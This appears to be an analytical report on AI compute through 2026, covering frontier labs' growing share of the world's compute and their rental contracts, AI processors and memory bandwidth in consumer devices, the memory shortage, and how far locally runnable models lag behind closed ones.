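The final training run of a released model uses only a small part of a lab's research compute. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its research compute for experiments and other research. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training, so its total compute overstates its capacity to serve users.

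Research and inference are becoming harder to separate because researchers now use coding agents, which run on inference, to do research. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of these agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month.

Cloud companies sell labs' models to their own customers, and a lab usually can't switch the chips used for this to research. Before 2026, Microsoft kept 80% of the revenue from the OpenAI models it sold this way and paid for the compute. Anthropic instead records all such revenue as its own, pays for the compute and gives the cloud company a share. Epoch AI therefore counts these chips for Anthropic but not for OpenAI.

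### How quickly two labs could take most of the compute

OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 2.9 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 18% of the world's operating AI compute. In a simple scenario from Epoch AI, two labs start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, so their share grows by a third each year (4 ÷ 3 = 1.33).

| Years from the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
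|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world AI compute | 20% | 27% | 36% | 47% | 63% | 84% |

The share doubles in about two and a half years. It would pass 100% within six years, so the labs' faster growth must eventually end. After that, they can expand only as fast as the industry produces and installs chips. Epoch AI calculates that for the labs to keep quadrupling their compute, annual spending on AI chips and data centers would then have to more than double each year, starting from about $1 trillion. That would be feasible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth.

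The scenario may end sooner because other customers hold long contracts for much of the world's compute. A lab can buy out such a contract or outbid others, but both become more expensive as the remaining supply shrinks.

In 2025 the two labs gained share at least as fast as in the scenario. By Epoch AI's main estimates, their combined compute grew almost fivefold. With the higher 2024 estimate for OpenAI, which is based on its cloud spending, the growth was about fourfold, the same as in the scenario.

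### The evidence from 2026

*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You of Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending has been roughly tripling each year, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. The world's stock of AI compute grew more slowly, about 2.6-fold in a year, so both labs seem to be gaining share.

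But spending can grow faster than compute. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that $5.0 billion of Anthropic's third-quarter spending went to compute on short-term contracts, which Anthropic told investors costs significantly more. As a rough indication of the difference, Google is paying SpaceX about $4.50 per H100e-hour if the 110,000 GPUs in their contract are Blackwells, roughly three times the price of a long contract in August 2025.

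These prices allow a rough estimate of how much compute Anthropic's spending bought. Anthropic reportedly spent about $3 billion on compute in the first quarter of 2026, or about $1.17 per H100e-hour for the 1.19 million H100e it had at the start of the year. At that price, the $4.9 billion it spent on longer contracts in the third quarter would pay for 1.9 million H100e. The other $5.0 billion, at $4.50 an hour, would pay for 0.5 million.

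Anthropic would then have had about 2.4 million H100e, double its total at the end of 2025, although its quarterly spending had more than tripled since the first quarter. Its share of the world's operating compute would have risen from about 7% to 8%, compared with about 9% at the scenario's pace of growth. The prices are too uncertain for that difference to mean much.

Some outside forecasters expected Anthropic and OpenAI each to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. This looks too high for Anthropic. At the efficiency of its 2025 chips, 5 gigawatts would power 4.3 million H100e. Even if Anthropic had paid only $1.17 per H100e-hour for all its compute, its third-quarter spending would have paid for about 3.8 million H100e.

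Anthropic's future commitments are much larger. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $451.6 billion of the $900.9 billion falls before the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026. If Anthropic's compute spending continued to quadruple each year, it would reach about $100 billion in those 12 months, so Anthropic would have to sign more contracts or keep renting at short notice.

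*Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX's AI Profit* (Parekh, 2026) reports that an earlier draft of Anthropic's filing showed commitments of $111 billion for Google's cloud, $110 billion for Amazon's, $31 billion for Microsoft's and more than $160 billion for Broadcom's TPUs. Some of this compute may never arrive, because about $213.8 billion of the commitments that Anthropic disclosed on November 2 either depend on conditions, such as a supplier finding financing, or can be terminated. Nearly all of that money falls due after September 2027.

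SpaceX's rentals are further evidence that compute is moving toward the labs with the most demand. By mid-2026 SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e at its two Colossus sites. Renting about 280,000 to Anthropic and a similar amount to Google would leave its own lab with around 840,000, before any expansion. SpaceX expected to gain more from renting out those chips than from using them to train and run its own models, at least for a while. Google's rental may not help DeepMind, since Google could use the chips for its cloud customers.

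### What landlords can take back

The agreement between Anthropic and SpaceX runs through May 2029, but either company can end it with 90 days' notice. By November 2026 the companies had two agreements, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. The initial periods end in January and March 2027, so Anthropic could lose the first block of chips by early April.

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the company asked for a short-term deal because it might need the compute back, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. The research firm PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. A move could also take longer than 90 days, since few providers have hundreds of thousands of spare chips.

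Anthropic's longer contracts are harder to cancel, but they also tie it to competitors. Google, which sells the rival Gemini models, supplies Anthropic with chips, rents it cloud capacity and guarantees rent on its data centers. At Lake Mariner, Google can take over the lease if Fluidstack defaults, which could leave Google in control of the building where Anthropic's chips run.

Companies that rent out compute may be unable to deliver it. Anthropic warned investors that some of its suppliers need outside loans to buy chips and build capacity. One commitment, worth $34.9 billion, ends if the cloud company Lambda does not secure the lease on its facility.

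Sources disagree about how serious this risk is. In August 2026 Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's deals that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on labs' growth. In October Musk wrote that debt markets had almost closed to companies that depend on AI data centers for revenue. Musk's company competes with those borrowers, so his claim is weak evidence on its own. But Epoch AI's main examples predate October and had guarantees from Broadcom or Google.

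A lab also has to pay for its compute even when demand falls. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) notes that much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers without long-term contracts. Anthropic's costs are already volatile. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

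The companies that rent out chips depend on the labs too, so they have a reason to keep the chips available. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. At the end of 2025, Anthropic may have been using more than half of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, and Amazon would struggle to find another customer that large for them.

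## 2017 to 2026: AI hardware in phones, PCs and home machines

People own the AI processors in their phones and PCs, so no cloud company can withdraw them at 90 days' notice. For running a language model, the amount of memory in the device and how fast the processor can read it often matter more than the processor's TOPS rating.

### Phones and PCs get AI processors

An NPU (neural processing unit) is the part of a phone or PC chip designed to run AI models. It uses less energy per operation than the chip's general-purpose parts. The first phones with NPUs went on sale in 2017. Huawei rated the NPU in its Kirin 970 chip at 1.92 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. Apple rated the NPU in the iPhone 8 and iPhone X's A11 chip at 0.6 trillion, which was enough for the iPhone X to recognize its owner's face.

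Apple's rating for its phone chips rose to 5 TOPS in 2018, 17 in 2022 and 35 in 2023. The 2023 doubling was probably a change in how Apple counted. Seven weeks after announcing the 35-TOPS phone chip, Apple rated the M3, a laptop chip of the same generation, at 18 TOPS. Apple most likely counted 8-bit operations for the phone chip and 16-bit operations for the laptop chip.

In 2023 AMD and Intel released their first laptop chips with NPUs, which could perform about 10 TOPS. In May 2024 Microsoft announced Copilot+ PCs, a label for computers with an NPU of at least 40 TOPS, 16 GB of memory and 256 GB of storage. Microsoft reserved some Windows features for them, such as Recall, which lets users search a history of their screen. Only Qualcomm's Snapdragon X chips qualified when the first models went on sale that June, but AMD and Intel had qualifying chips within months.

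A desktop with an Nvidia RTX 4090 did not qualify, although that gaming card can do about 660 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second. Microsoft's requirement applied only to NPUs, which can run such features in the background on battery power, while the RTX 4090 draws up to 450 watts.

Apple and Qualcomm mostly advertise their newest phone chips by the improvement over the previous model. Apple (2026) says the A20 Pro in the iPhone 18 Pro has 50% more memory bandwidth than the A19 Pro, and Apple also promises twice the NPU compute. Qualcomm says the NPU in its Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 is 37% faster. In *Apple's A20 Pro chip puts the iPhone 18 Pro well ahead*, Triggs (2026) cautions that twice the compute may not mean twice the performance. The A20 Pro's NPU also adds support for 8-bit floating-point numbers, which Qualcomm's and MediaTek's NPUs already had.

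An NPU's rating also excludes AI compute elsewhere on the chip. Apple has added AI circuits to its graphics processors. MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro* (2026) reports that these circuits gave the M5 laptop chip more than four times the peak AI compute of the M4's graphics processor. The M6, from August 2026, added nearly 30% more.

The table lists makers' ratings and launch prices for several devices. Nvidia rates its chips on 4-bit numbers and assumes that they can skip zeros, so dividing its ratings by four gives the dense 8-bit rate.

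| Device | Advertised AI rating | Dense 8-bit TOPS | Memory | Bandwidth | Power | US launch price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone with Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 | Relative speed only | unknown | typically 12 to 16 GB | 77 GB/s | a few watts | about $900 to $1,300 |
| Laptop with Snapdragon X Plus | 45 TOPS, 8-bit (NPU) | 45 | 16 GB or more | 135 GB/s | roughly 20 to 40 W | from about $1,000 |
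| Nvidia RTX 5060 gaming card | 614 TOPS, 4-bit, skipping zeros | 154 | 8 GB | 448 GB/s | 145 W | $299 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 gaming card | 3,352 TOPS, 4-bit, skipping zeros | 838 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 575 W | $1,999 |
| Framework Desktop with AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | 50 TOPS, 8-bit (NPU) | 50 | 128 GB | 256 GB/s | 120 W (chip) | $1,999 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark desktop | 1,000 TOPS, 4-bit, skipping zeros | 250 | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 240 W (power supply) | $3,999 |
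| Apple Mac Studio with M3 Ultra | none for the whole chip | unknown | 96 GB or more | 819 GB/s | 270 W | $3,999 |

The last three machines use the kind of memory found in phones and laptops. They have much more memory than an RTX 5090, so they can hold models several times larger, but they read them more slowly.

### The speed limit for generating text

Because the processor has to read the model's weights again for each token, it cannot produce tokens faster than the memory supplies the weights:

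tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

A model with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 4 GB. Jon Peddie Research lists LPDDR5X-9600 memory for the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5, which means 9.6 billion transfers per second on each data line. With the usual 64 lines, the phone can read 614 gigabits, or about 77 GB, per second. If it reads the whole model to generate each token, it can produce at most about 19 tokens per second.

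Qualcomm's datasheet for the Snapdragon X Plus lists a memory bandwidth of 135 GB per second, which limits the same model to about 34 tokens per second on a laptop with that chip. The limit on an RTX 5090 is about 448. If the A19 Pro also reads 77 GB per second, Apple's 50% increase brings the iPhone 18 Pro to about 115 GB per second, for a limit of about 29 tokens per second. Notebookcheck notes that leaks before the launch pointed to 96 data lines instead of 64, which would account for the full 50%, though Apple has not confirmed the number of lines.

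Processing power hardly limits these speeds. At two operations per weight, each token takes about 16 billion operations, so a 45-TOPS NPU could in theory produce 2,800 tokens per second. The laptop's memory can supply weights fast enough for only about 1% of that rate, so doubling the NPU's TOPS would barely speed up the laptop's output.

TOPS matter more when the model reads its input, because the processor can handle many tokens each time it loads the weights. A 20,000-token document requires at least 320 trillion operations, which take about 7 seconds on a 45-TOPS NPU and 0.4 seconds on an RTX 5090 if both run at their peak. An agent that reads many documents and web pages would benefit from a faster NPU.

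Memory on the processor chip is faster but far too small for the weights. According to Android Authority, Qualcomm's next NPU has more shared memory, which reduces its dependence on the phone's main memory, but Qualcomm hasn't said how much more. The Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5's graphics processor has an 18-megabyte cache, which could hold less than 0.5% of the 4 GB model.

Long conversations slow generation further, because the model stores intermediate results for every earlier token and reads them again for each new one. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, stores about 131 kilobytes per token at 16-bit precision. After 8,000 tokens, the phone must read about 5 GB for each new token, which lowers its limit from 19 to 15 tokens per second. After 32,000 tokens, the limit is about 9.

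Speculative decoding can exceed the limit given by the formula. A small model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one reading of its weights. If each reading yields three tokens, the limit roughly triples, before accounting for the time the small model takes. The gain depends on how often the predictions are right.

Qualcomm has advertised up to 220 tokens per second for the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5. The chip can read 77 GB from memory per second, which at 220 tokens per second allows only 0.35 GB per token, or about 700 million weights at 4 bits. So Qualcomm's figure must come from a very small model, speculative decoding or both.

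An H100 running the same model for one user can generate at most about 840 tokens per second, less than twice the limit of an RTX 5090. Most of the H100's cost advantage comes from batching requests. A household could also batch requests on a gaming card, but it would rarely have a hundred at once.

### Quantization and mixture-of-experts models

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, and halving the bits doubles the limit. At 16 bits, the 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB, so a 77 GB-per-second phone could produce at most 5 tokens per second, if the model fit in memory. The limit is 10 tokens per second at 8 bits, 19 at 4 bits and 38 at 2 bits. Quality usually drops noticeably somewhere below 4 bits. Real 4-bit files are a little larger than this calculation suggests because they include scaling factors that help recover the original weights.

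A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its weights into groups, called experts, and uses only a few experts for each token. The device needs enough memory for all the experts but reads only the ones in use. Suppose a 4-bit model has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion per token. It takes up 15 GB, but the processor reads 1.5 GB per token, a tenth as much as for an ordinary ("dense") model of the same size.

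| Device | 8 billion, dense | 30 billion, dense | 30 billion, 3 billion used per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone with 12 GB | 19 | does not fit | does not fit |
| Snapdragon laptop with 32 GB | 34 | 9 | 90 |
| DGX Spark | 68 | 18 | 182 |
| Mac Studio, M3 Ultra | 205 | 55 | 546 |
| RTX 5090 | 448 | 119 | about 1,200 |

The numbers are upper limits in tokens per second. Real speeds are lower, especially at the high end, where other steps start to take as long as reading the weights.

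Mixture-of-experts models therefore suit devices with a lot of fairly slow memory. A model with 120 billion parameters that uses 5 billion per token takes up 60 GB at 4 bits per parameter. It doesn't fit on an RTX 5090, but a DGX Spark could run it at up to about 109 tokens per second. Phones benefit least because few have enough memory for all the experts.

### Heat and battery life

Reading memory takes energy, which the device has to get rid of as heat. At roughly 5 trillionths of a joule per bit, reading 4 GB for each token takes about 0.16 joules. At 19 tokens per second, the memory alone would use about 3 watts. A phone can typically get rid of 3 to 5 watts for long periods without becoming uncomfortable to hold, and its processor needs power too.

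Phones therefore slow down under steady load. Triggs found that phone processors often do well in short benchmarks but lose much of their performance after several minutes. Apple claims 40% better sustained performance for the iPhone 18 Pro than for its predecessor, partly because a new vapor chamber carries heat away from the processor and memory. Triggs had not yet tested that claim, and the tests of earlier phones measured graphics performance, so they only suggest how much a phone would slow down when running a language model.

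If the memory and processor together use 6 watts, a phone's 19-watt-hour battery lasts about three hours, enough to generate roughly 200,000 tokens at full speed. For an agent that works all day, battery life and heat may matter as much as the limit on generation speed.

A plugged-in machine avoids the battery problem, but its owner still pays for electricity. An RTX 5090 running at full power all day uses nearly 14 kilowatt-hours, which costs about $2 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The card often draws less power when it serves a single user, because its arithmetic units are mostly idle.

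### How many AI-capable devices there are

Market research firms count AI-capable devices mainly by their processors, but their definitions differ. IDC defines a "GenAI smartphone" as one whose neural processing unit (NPU) can perform at least 30 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Gartner counts any computer with an NPU as an "AI PC", including Apple's Macs since late 2020. Gartner's total therefore includes laptops with a quarter of the NPU performance that Microsoft requires for Copilot+ PCs.

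| Category | Minimum NPU | Estimated shipments, 2025 | Share of market |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI smartphone (IDC) | 30 TOPS, 8-bit | about 370 million | 30% |
| AI PC (Gartner) | any NPU | about 78 million | 31% |
| Copilot+ PC (Microsoft) | 40 TOPS | no published total | unknown |

Both shipment figures are forecasts from August 2025. With IDC's earlier estimates of about 50 million GenAI phones in 2023 and 234 million in 2024, they imply about 650 million such phones by the end of 2025.

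The 2026 total depends on how many of the year's phones meet the threshold. IDC's December 2026 forecast implies that Apple will ship about 254 million iPhones this year, nearly all of which should meet it. If 30% to 45% of all new phones meet it, around one billion capable phones will have shipped from 2023 to the end of 2026, about a fifth of the 4.8 billion phones shipped in that period. Few of the capable phones are old enough for their owners to have thrown them away.

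Gartner's figures imply that about 116 million AI PCs shipped in 2024 and 2025. If AI PCs make up 31% to 50% of 2026 sales, the three-year total will be 195 to 245 million, not counting older Macs. Even with those Macs, AI PCs would be a minority of the roughly 1.5 billion PCs in use.

IDC (2025) predicted in February 2025 that most new PCs would be capable of generative AI by 2026. A year later, Gartner (2026) said that rising prices would keep AI PCs from reaching half the market until 2028. Because Gartner's definition of an AI PC is looser than IDC's, IDC's prediction is unlikely to prove right even under its own definition.

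None of these counts shows how many devices can run a useful language model. An 8 GB phone can meet IDC's criteria but have too little free memory for a 4 GB model after the operating system and other apps use some of it. Gartner's definition excludes gaming PCs without an NPU, which are among the best consumer machines for language models. Nvidia has said more than 100 million PCs have its RTX graphics processors, though many of these processors have 8 GB of memory or less.

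### The memory shortage

Phones and PCs use DRAM as working memory and NAND flash for storage, and data centers need large amounts of both. Three companies, SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of the world's DRAM. High-bandwidth memory for AI chips is also DRAM. It is made on the same kind of silicon wafer as phone memory, but Micron estimates that each gigabyte takes up about three times as much wafer capacity.

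Each GPU in an Nvidia GB200 rack has 186 GB of high-bandwidth memory, which uses as much wafer capacity as 558 GB of ordinary DRAM. The accompanying processors add about 240 GB per GPU of LPDDR5X, which phones also use. Together, they take up enough wafer capacity to make the memory for about 65 phones with 12 GB each.

Demand for AI memory outgrew supply in late 2025. IDC's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (December 2025) warned that the shortage could last well into 2027. Manufacturers were shifting capacity from consumer memory to more profitable AI memory, according to DQIndia's *Global memory shortage crisis*. According to IDC's December 2026 estimate, AI customers had secured about half of the available DRAM and NAND capacity through long-term agreements and orders.

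Memory prices rose quickly. TweakTown's *PC and smartphone markets to shrink in 2026 thanks to DRAM pricing* reported that a 2 GB DDR5 chip, a common type in PCs, more than doubled in price in a month, to $24.80 on November 17, 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, average prices rose by 47% for DRAM and 63% for NAND, according to TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026).

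By October 2026, phone makers' memory costs had risen about 350% in a year, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). The increase had slowed to a little over 10% a quarter.

IDC (2026) found that device makers rushed to ship products before the higher costs took effect, which delayed the decline. In the third quarter of 2026, phone shipments fell 22% from a year earlier to 255 million, the largest drop in any quarter on record, and IDC warned that the market would fall further. The shipment figure may overstate demand, because some makers had increased production in case components became scarcer, and their phones may not sell.

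| | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone shipments | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
| Phones under $200 | 533 million | 285 million | about 180 million |
| Average phone price | about $455 | about $585 | $682 |
| PC shipments | about 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |

The table uses IDC's December 2026 forecast, as reported by TechSpot and Gangwar (2026) in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*. The average phone prices for 2025 and 2026 and the PC shipments for 2025 are calculated from the growth rates. IDC has had trouble predicting how far phone shipments will fall in 2026. It forecast a drop of 13.9% in the spring, 16.7% in August and 14% in December.

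AI-capable phones are less affected than the fall in total shipments suggests. IDC's figures imply that shipments of phones costing $200 or more will rise from about 735 million in 2025 to 805 million in 2026. Some of that increase comes from the same phones being sold at higher prices, but most of the overall decline is in cheap phones that could not have run a useful language model. IDC's *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (2026) reports that shipments of phones under $100 fell almost 60% in the second quarter. People who relied on those phones now have to pay more, buy secondhand or keep an old one.

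For people who can still buy a new device, the bigger problem may be how much memory it has. iTiger's *IDC Forecasts 11.3% Drop in Global PC Shipments for 2026* gives IDC's example of a phone that came with 12 GB of memory a year earlier and might now come with 8 GB at the same price. IDC also expected PCs to have less memory. A 4 GB language model would leave 8 GB for everything else on the 12 GB phone, but 4 GB on the 8 GB phone. The newer phone could therefore run fewer models even if it had a faster NPU.

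Gartner's February forecast also seems to assume less memory per PC. Gartner expected memory and storage prices to rise 130% by the end of 2026, but memory's share of a PC's component costs to rise only from 16% to 23%. If PCs kept the same components and no other prices changed, the share would rise to about 30%. Either PC makers would put less memory in each PC, or the prices they pay would rise by less than 130%.

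People are also keeping their devices longer, which slows the spread of newer ones that can run AI models. Gartner expected the lifetime of consumers' PCs to increase by 20% by the end of 2026.

IDC expects some relief in the second half of 2028, when memory makers add capacity, but much of that capacity is likely to go first to AI and server customers because they bring higher margins. Data center operators can outbid phone makers because they earn money from their memory around the clock, while a phone's owner uses its memory for AI only occasionally.

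### Where inference will run

In *AI beyond data centers* (2025), the consultancy Access Partnership predicted that everyday inference would increasingly move to phones, PCs and other devices, while training and the heaviest inference stayed in data centers. But Deloitte, another consultancy, predicted the same year that almost all AI computing in 2026 would still take place in large data centers or on expensive servers that companies own.

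Access Partnership and Deloitte both have a commercial interest in the subject. Access Partnership advises companies and governments on technology policy, and in its report it asks governments for grants and tax credits for on-device chips and small models. Deloitte sells consulting to businesses that invest in AI, and its forecast gives them reason to keep investing in data centers and servers. Qualcomm has an even more direct interest because it promotes phone chips for on-device agents. IDC and Gartner sell research to device makers, among others, so they have some reason to promote AI PCs and phones as new categories.

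Access Partnership's argument is based on a projected shortage of data center capacity in 2030. It expects demand for inference to reach 32.8 × 10^30 operations a year, while data centers will be able to supply only 14.1 × 10^30. Devices could make up part of the difference. But the supply estimate depends on commitments that data center operators had made by 2025, and they have since announced far more. The demand estimate is also uncertain because it assumes that generative AI will need 125 times as much compute in 2030 as in 2024.

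The report also says that moving inference to devices would cut its power use by up to 90%. That is unlikely if the device and the data center run the same model. On the assumptions above, a phone uses about 0.3 joules per token to run the 8-billion-parameter model. An H100 serving 100 users, each with a 1,000-token conversation, reads about 17 GB from memory for every 100 tokens, so it could produce up to about 19,600 tokens per second. At 1,450 watts, including its share of the server's power, it would use roughly 0.07 joules per token. Even allowing for cooling and for chips that run below this limit, the data center probably uses less energy. A device can still save energy if its small model replaces a much larger one in the cloud, which is probably what the 90% figure reflects.

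Deloitte's main argument was that NPUs are powerful enough only for simple requests, such as summarizing an email. Newer models often generate thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. A phone that generates 19 tokens per second takes almost nine minutes to produce 10,000 tokens. An RTX 5090 could generate them in 22 seconds, so Deloitte's argument applies to phones and ordinary laptops but not to the best home machines.

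So far, Deloitte's forecast has been more accurate. AI companies have kept signing contracts for data centers and buying up memory, and even Apple, which earns most of its money from devices, sends harder requests to servers. Hundreds of millions of people have bought phones and PCs with NPUs, as Deloitte also predicted, but this has not noticeably reduced demand for data centers. The evidence is indirect because no one publishes a reliable count of how much inference runs on devices. Some of that inference, such as sorting photos or transcribing speech, may never have run in a data center.

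Access Partnership's forecast extends to 2030, so it could still come true. Better small models and cheaper memory would help, though IDC does not expect much relief on memory before late 2028. Devices can also work without a connection and keep private data on the device, which may be enough to move some tasks to phones and PCs even if a data center could do them more cheaply.

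## 2023 to 2026: which models consumer devices can run

A device can run a language model at a useful speed only if the model fits in its fast memory alongside the operating system and any open apps. The best models that fit on a high-end gaming card have usually taken six months to a year to match the best closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. The models that phones can run are further behind.

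### What fits in memory

A running model needs memory for its weights, for the cache of intermediate results from earlier tokens, and for the software that runs it. Epoch AI assumes a 4-bit model takes 0.54 bytes per weight. For a 32 GB RTX 5090, it allows about 7 GB for the cache of an 8,000-token conversation and 2 GB for software, which leaves 23 GB, enough for about 40 billion weights. The older RTX 4090, with 24 GB, has room for about 27 billion.

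The table uses the same 0.54 bytes per weight for other devices. The memory left for weights on these devices is a rough guess because it depends on the operating system and open apps.

| Device | Memory left for weights | Largest 4-bit model | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone with 8 GB | about 2.5 GB | about 5 billion parameters | LFM2.5-2.6B |
| Phone with 12 GB | about 5 GB | about 9 billion | Qwen3.5 9B |
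| Laptop with 16 GB | about 8 GB | about 15 billion | Qwen3.5 9B, with room to spare |
| RTX 5090 with 32 GB | about 23 GB | about 40 billion | Qwen3.6 35B-A3B |
| Desktop with 128 GB | about 100 GB | about 185 billion | DeepSeek V4 Flash, below 4 bits |

Four bits per weight is usually a good compromise between memory use and accuracy. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) found that a 14-billion-parameter model at 4 bits scored 49.0% on a set of graduate-level questions, while a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 48.5% at 16 bits. The larger model takes up slightly less memory, about 7.6 GB instead of 8 GB.

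Some models can be compressed further. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters and would need about 153 GB at 4 bits per weight. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) describes a version that stores most of the model's experts at about 2 bits and the more sensitive parts at 8. This version takes up 81 GB, so it fits on a machine with 128 GB of memory, though it loses some quality.

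The largest open-weight models are far too big to run on consumer devices. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). At 4-bit precision it would need about 1.5 terabytes of memory, more than eleven 128 GB machines have combined.

Long outputs lower the limits in the table. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that some reasoning models averaged 20,000 tokens per answer, which would raise its cache estimate from 7 GB to 16 GB. An RTX 5090 would then have room for only about 25 billion weights. Many newer models cache less data per token, so the limit may be higher for them.

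### The lag on a single gaming card

In August 2025, Epoch AI measured how far the best open-weight models that can run on a consumer graphics card lag behind the best models overall. It set a limit of 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and raised it to 40 billion once the RTX 5090 was available. It fitted one trend line to the top scores of the models within the limit over time and another to the top scores of all models. The lag is the average distance in months between the two lines.

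| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of several benchmarks | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Which of two answers users prefer | 12.4 months |

EXAONE 4.0 32B, an open-weight model from South Korea's LG, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored in December 2024. But by the time the LG model came out, the best closed model had reached 87%.

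The four measures are not independent, because the Intelligence Index included both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Epoch AI warned that developers of small models are more likely to optimize them for particular benchmarks, which would make the lag in everyday use longer than the lag in benchmark scores. The longer lag on LM Arena fits this warning, although user preferences have their own biases.

As of October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, includes no update to this study. Other data allow two rough checks.

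One estimate of the lag between closed models and those that consumer devices can run uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI gives a score of 144.9 to the hosted version of Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, which Alibaba released in February 2026 and which would take up about 19 GB at 4 bits. In Epoch AI's data, closed models passed that score between late March 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro came just below it, and mid-April, when OpenAI's o3 came in above it. That implies a lag of 10 to 11 months, but the score has a wide margin of error, so the true lag could be several months shorter or longer.

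The other check gives a shorter lag. Alibaba's later Qwen3.8-27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Tunguz. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, June 2026) shows that GPT-5.4 had reached at least 51 in March. Alibaba previewed the Qwen 3.8 family on July 19, so the 27-billion-parameter model was probably at least four and a half months behind. The best closed model had scored 60 by June.

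These checks suggest that the lag has not changed much since 2025. But they use different indexes and only one model each, so they can't show whether the lag is growing or shrinking.

Qwen3.8-27B also scores one point above GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 753 billion parameters. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) forecast at a conference that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would fit on an RTX 5090 in roughly 18 months. By the index, that has already happened. Osman may have been too pessimistic, but at least part of the explanation is that the index misses some of what a larger model can do, such as store more facts. Tunguz thinks that small models make up for storing fewer facts by reasoning for longer, which takes time on a home machine.

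Home models improved without needing more memory. Hugging Face reports that Apple's top MacBook Pro had 128 GB of memory in both May 2024 and May 2026, but the score of the best open-weight model it could run rose from 10 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis index. Those scores are for uncompressed models run in data centers, and a 4-bit compressed copy typically scores one to three points lower.

In *The LLM Time Machine*, Hammant tested successive models on one 128 GB laptop. Between September 2024 and April 2026, the best model shrank from 72 billion to 27 billion parameters, while its MMLU-Pro score rose from 71 to 86 and its speed rose from 8 to 22 tokens per second. Each speed is about half the limit that the laptop's memory bandwidth sets for that model.

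### The lag of open-weight models in general

The best open-weight models of any size have a shorter lag, but most people can run the largest ones only on rented hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed models on average between January and May 2026. An earlier estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

Epoch AI measured the lag for each day by taking the best open-weight model available and finding the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. This method favors open-weight models because ECI scores are uncertain, so an open-weight model can count as having caught up while its score is still lower. The lag is six months if the open-weight model must have the higher score.

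The average gap in capability was 8 ECI points. The frontier has gained about 14 points a year since late 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. This is closer to the stricter estimate than to the four months usually quoted. The real gap may be larger, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed labs don't always release their best models.

The lag also depends on the task. In autumn 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity and about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to five months on a set of narrow cybersecurity tasks, compared with six to ten months in its 2025 tests.

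### How many everyday questions local models can answer

Saad-Falcon and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, tested how much of people's ordinary use of AI could move to their own devices. They collected about one million questions, each needing a single answer. Half were prompts people sent to ChatGPT, and nearly all the rest were reasoning problems in subjects such as mathematics and physics. The researchers ran more than 20 models on hardware ranging from an Apple M4 Max desktop with 128 GB of memory to Nvidia's B200 data center GPU.

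The study's best-known result is that local models could answer 88.7% of the questions. A question counted as answered if any of the local models got it right, so to match that rate a user would have to know in advance which model to ask. Single models scored lower.

| Model | Smallest device above that could hold it at 4 bits | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Phone with 8 GB | about 50% |
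| Qwen3-14B | Laptop with 16 GB | about 60% |
| Qwen3-32B | RTX 5090 | about 70% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Desktop with 128 GB | 71% |
| Best local model for each question | Would need all the models | 88.7% |

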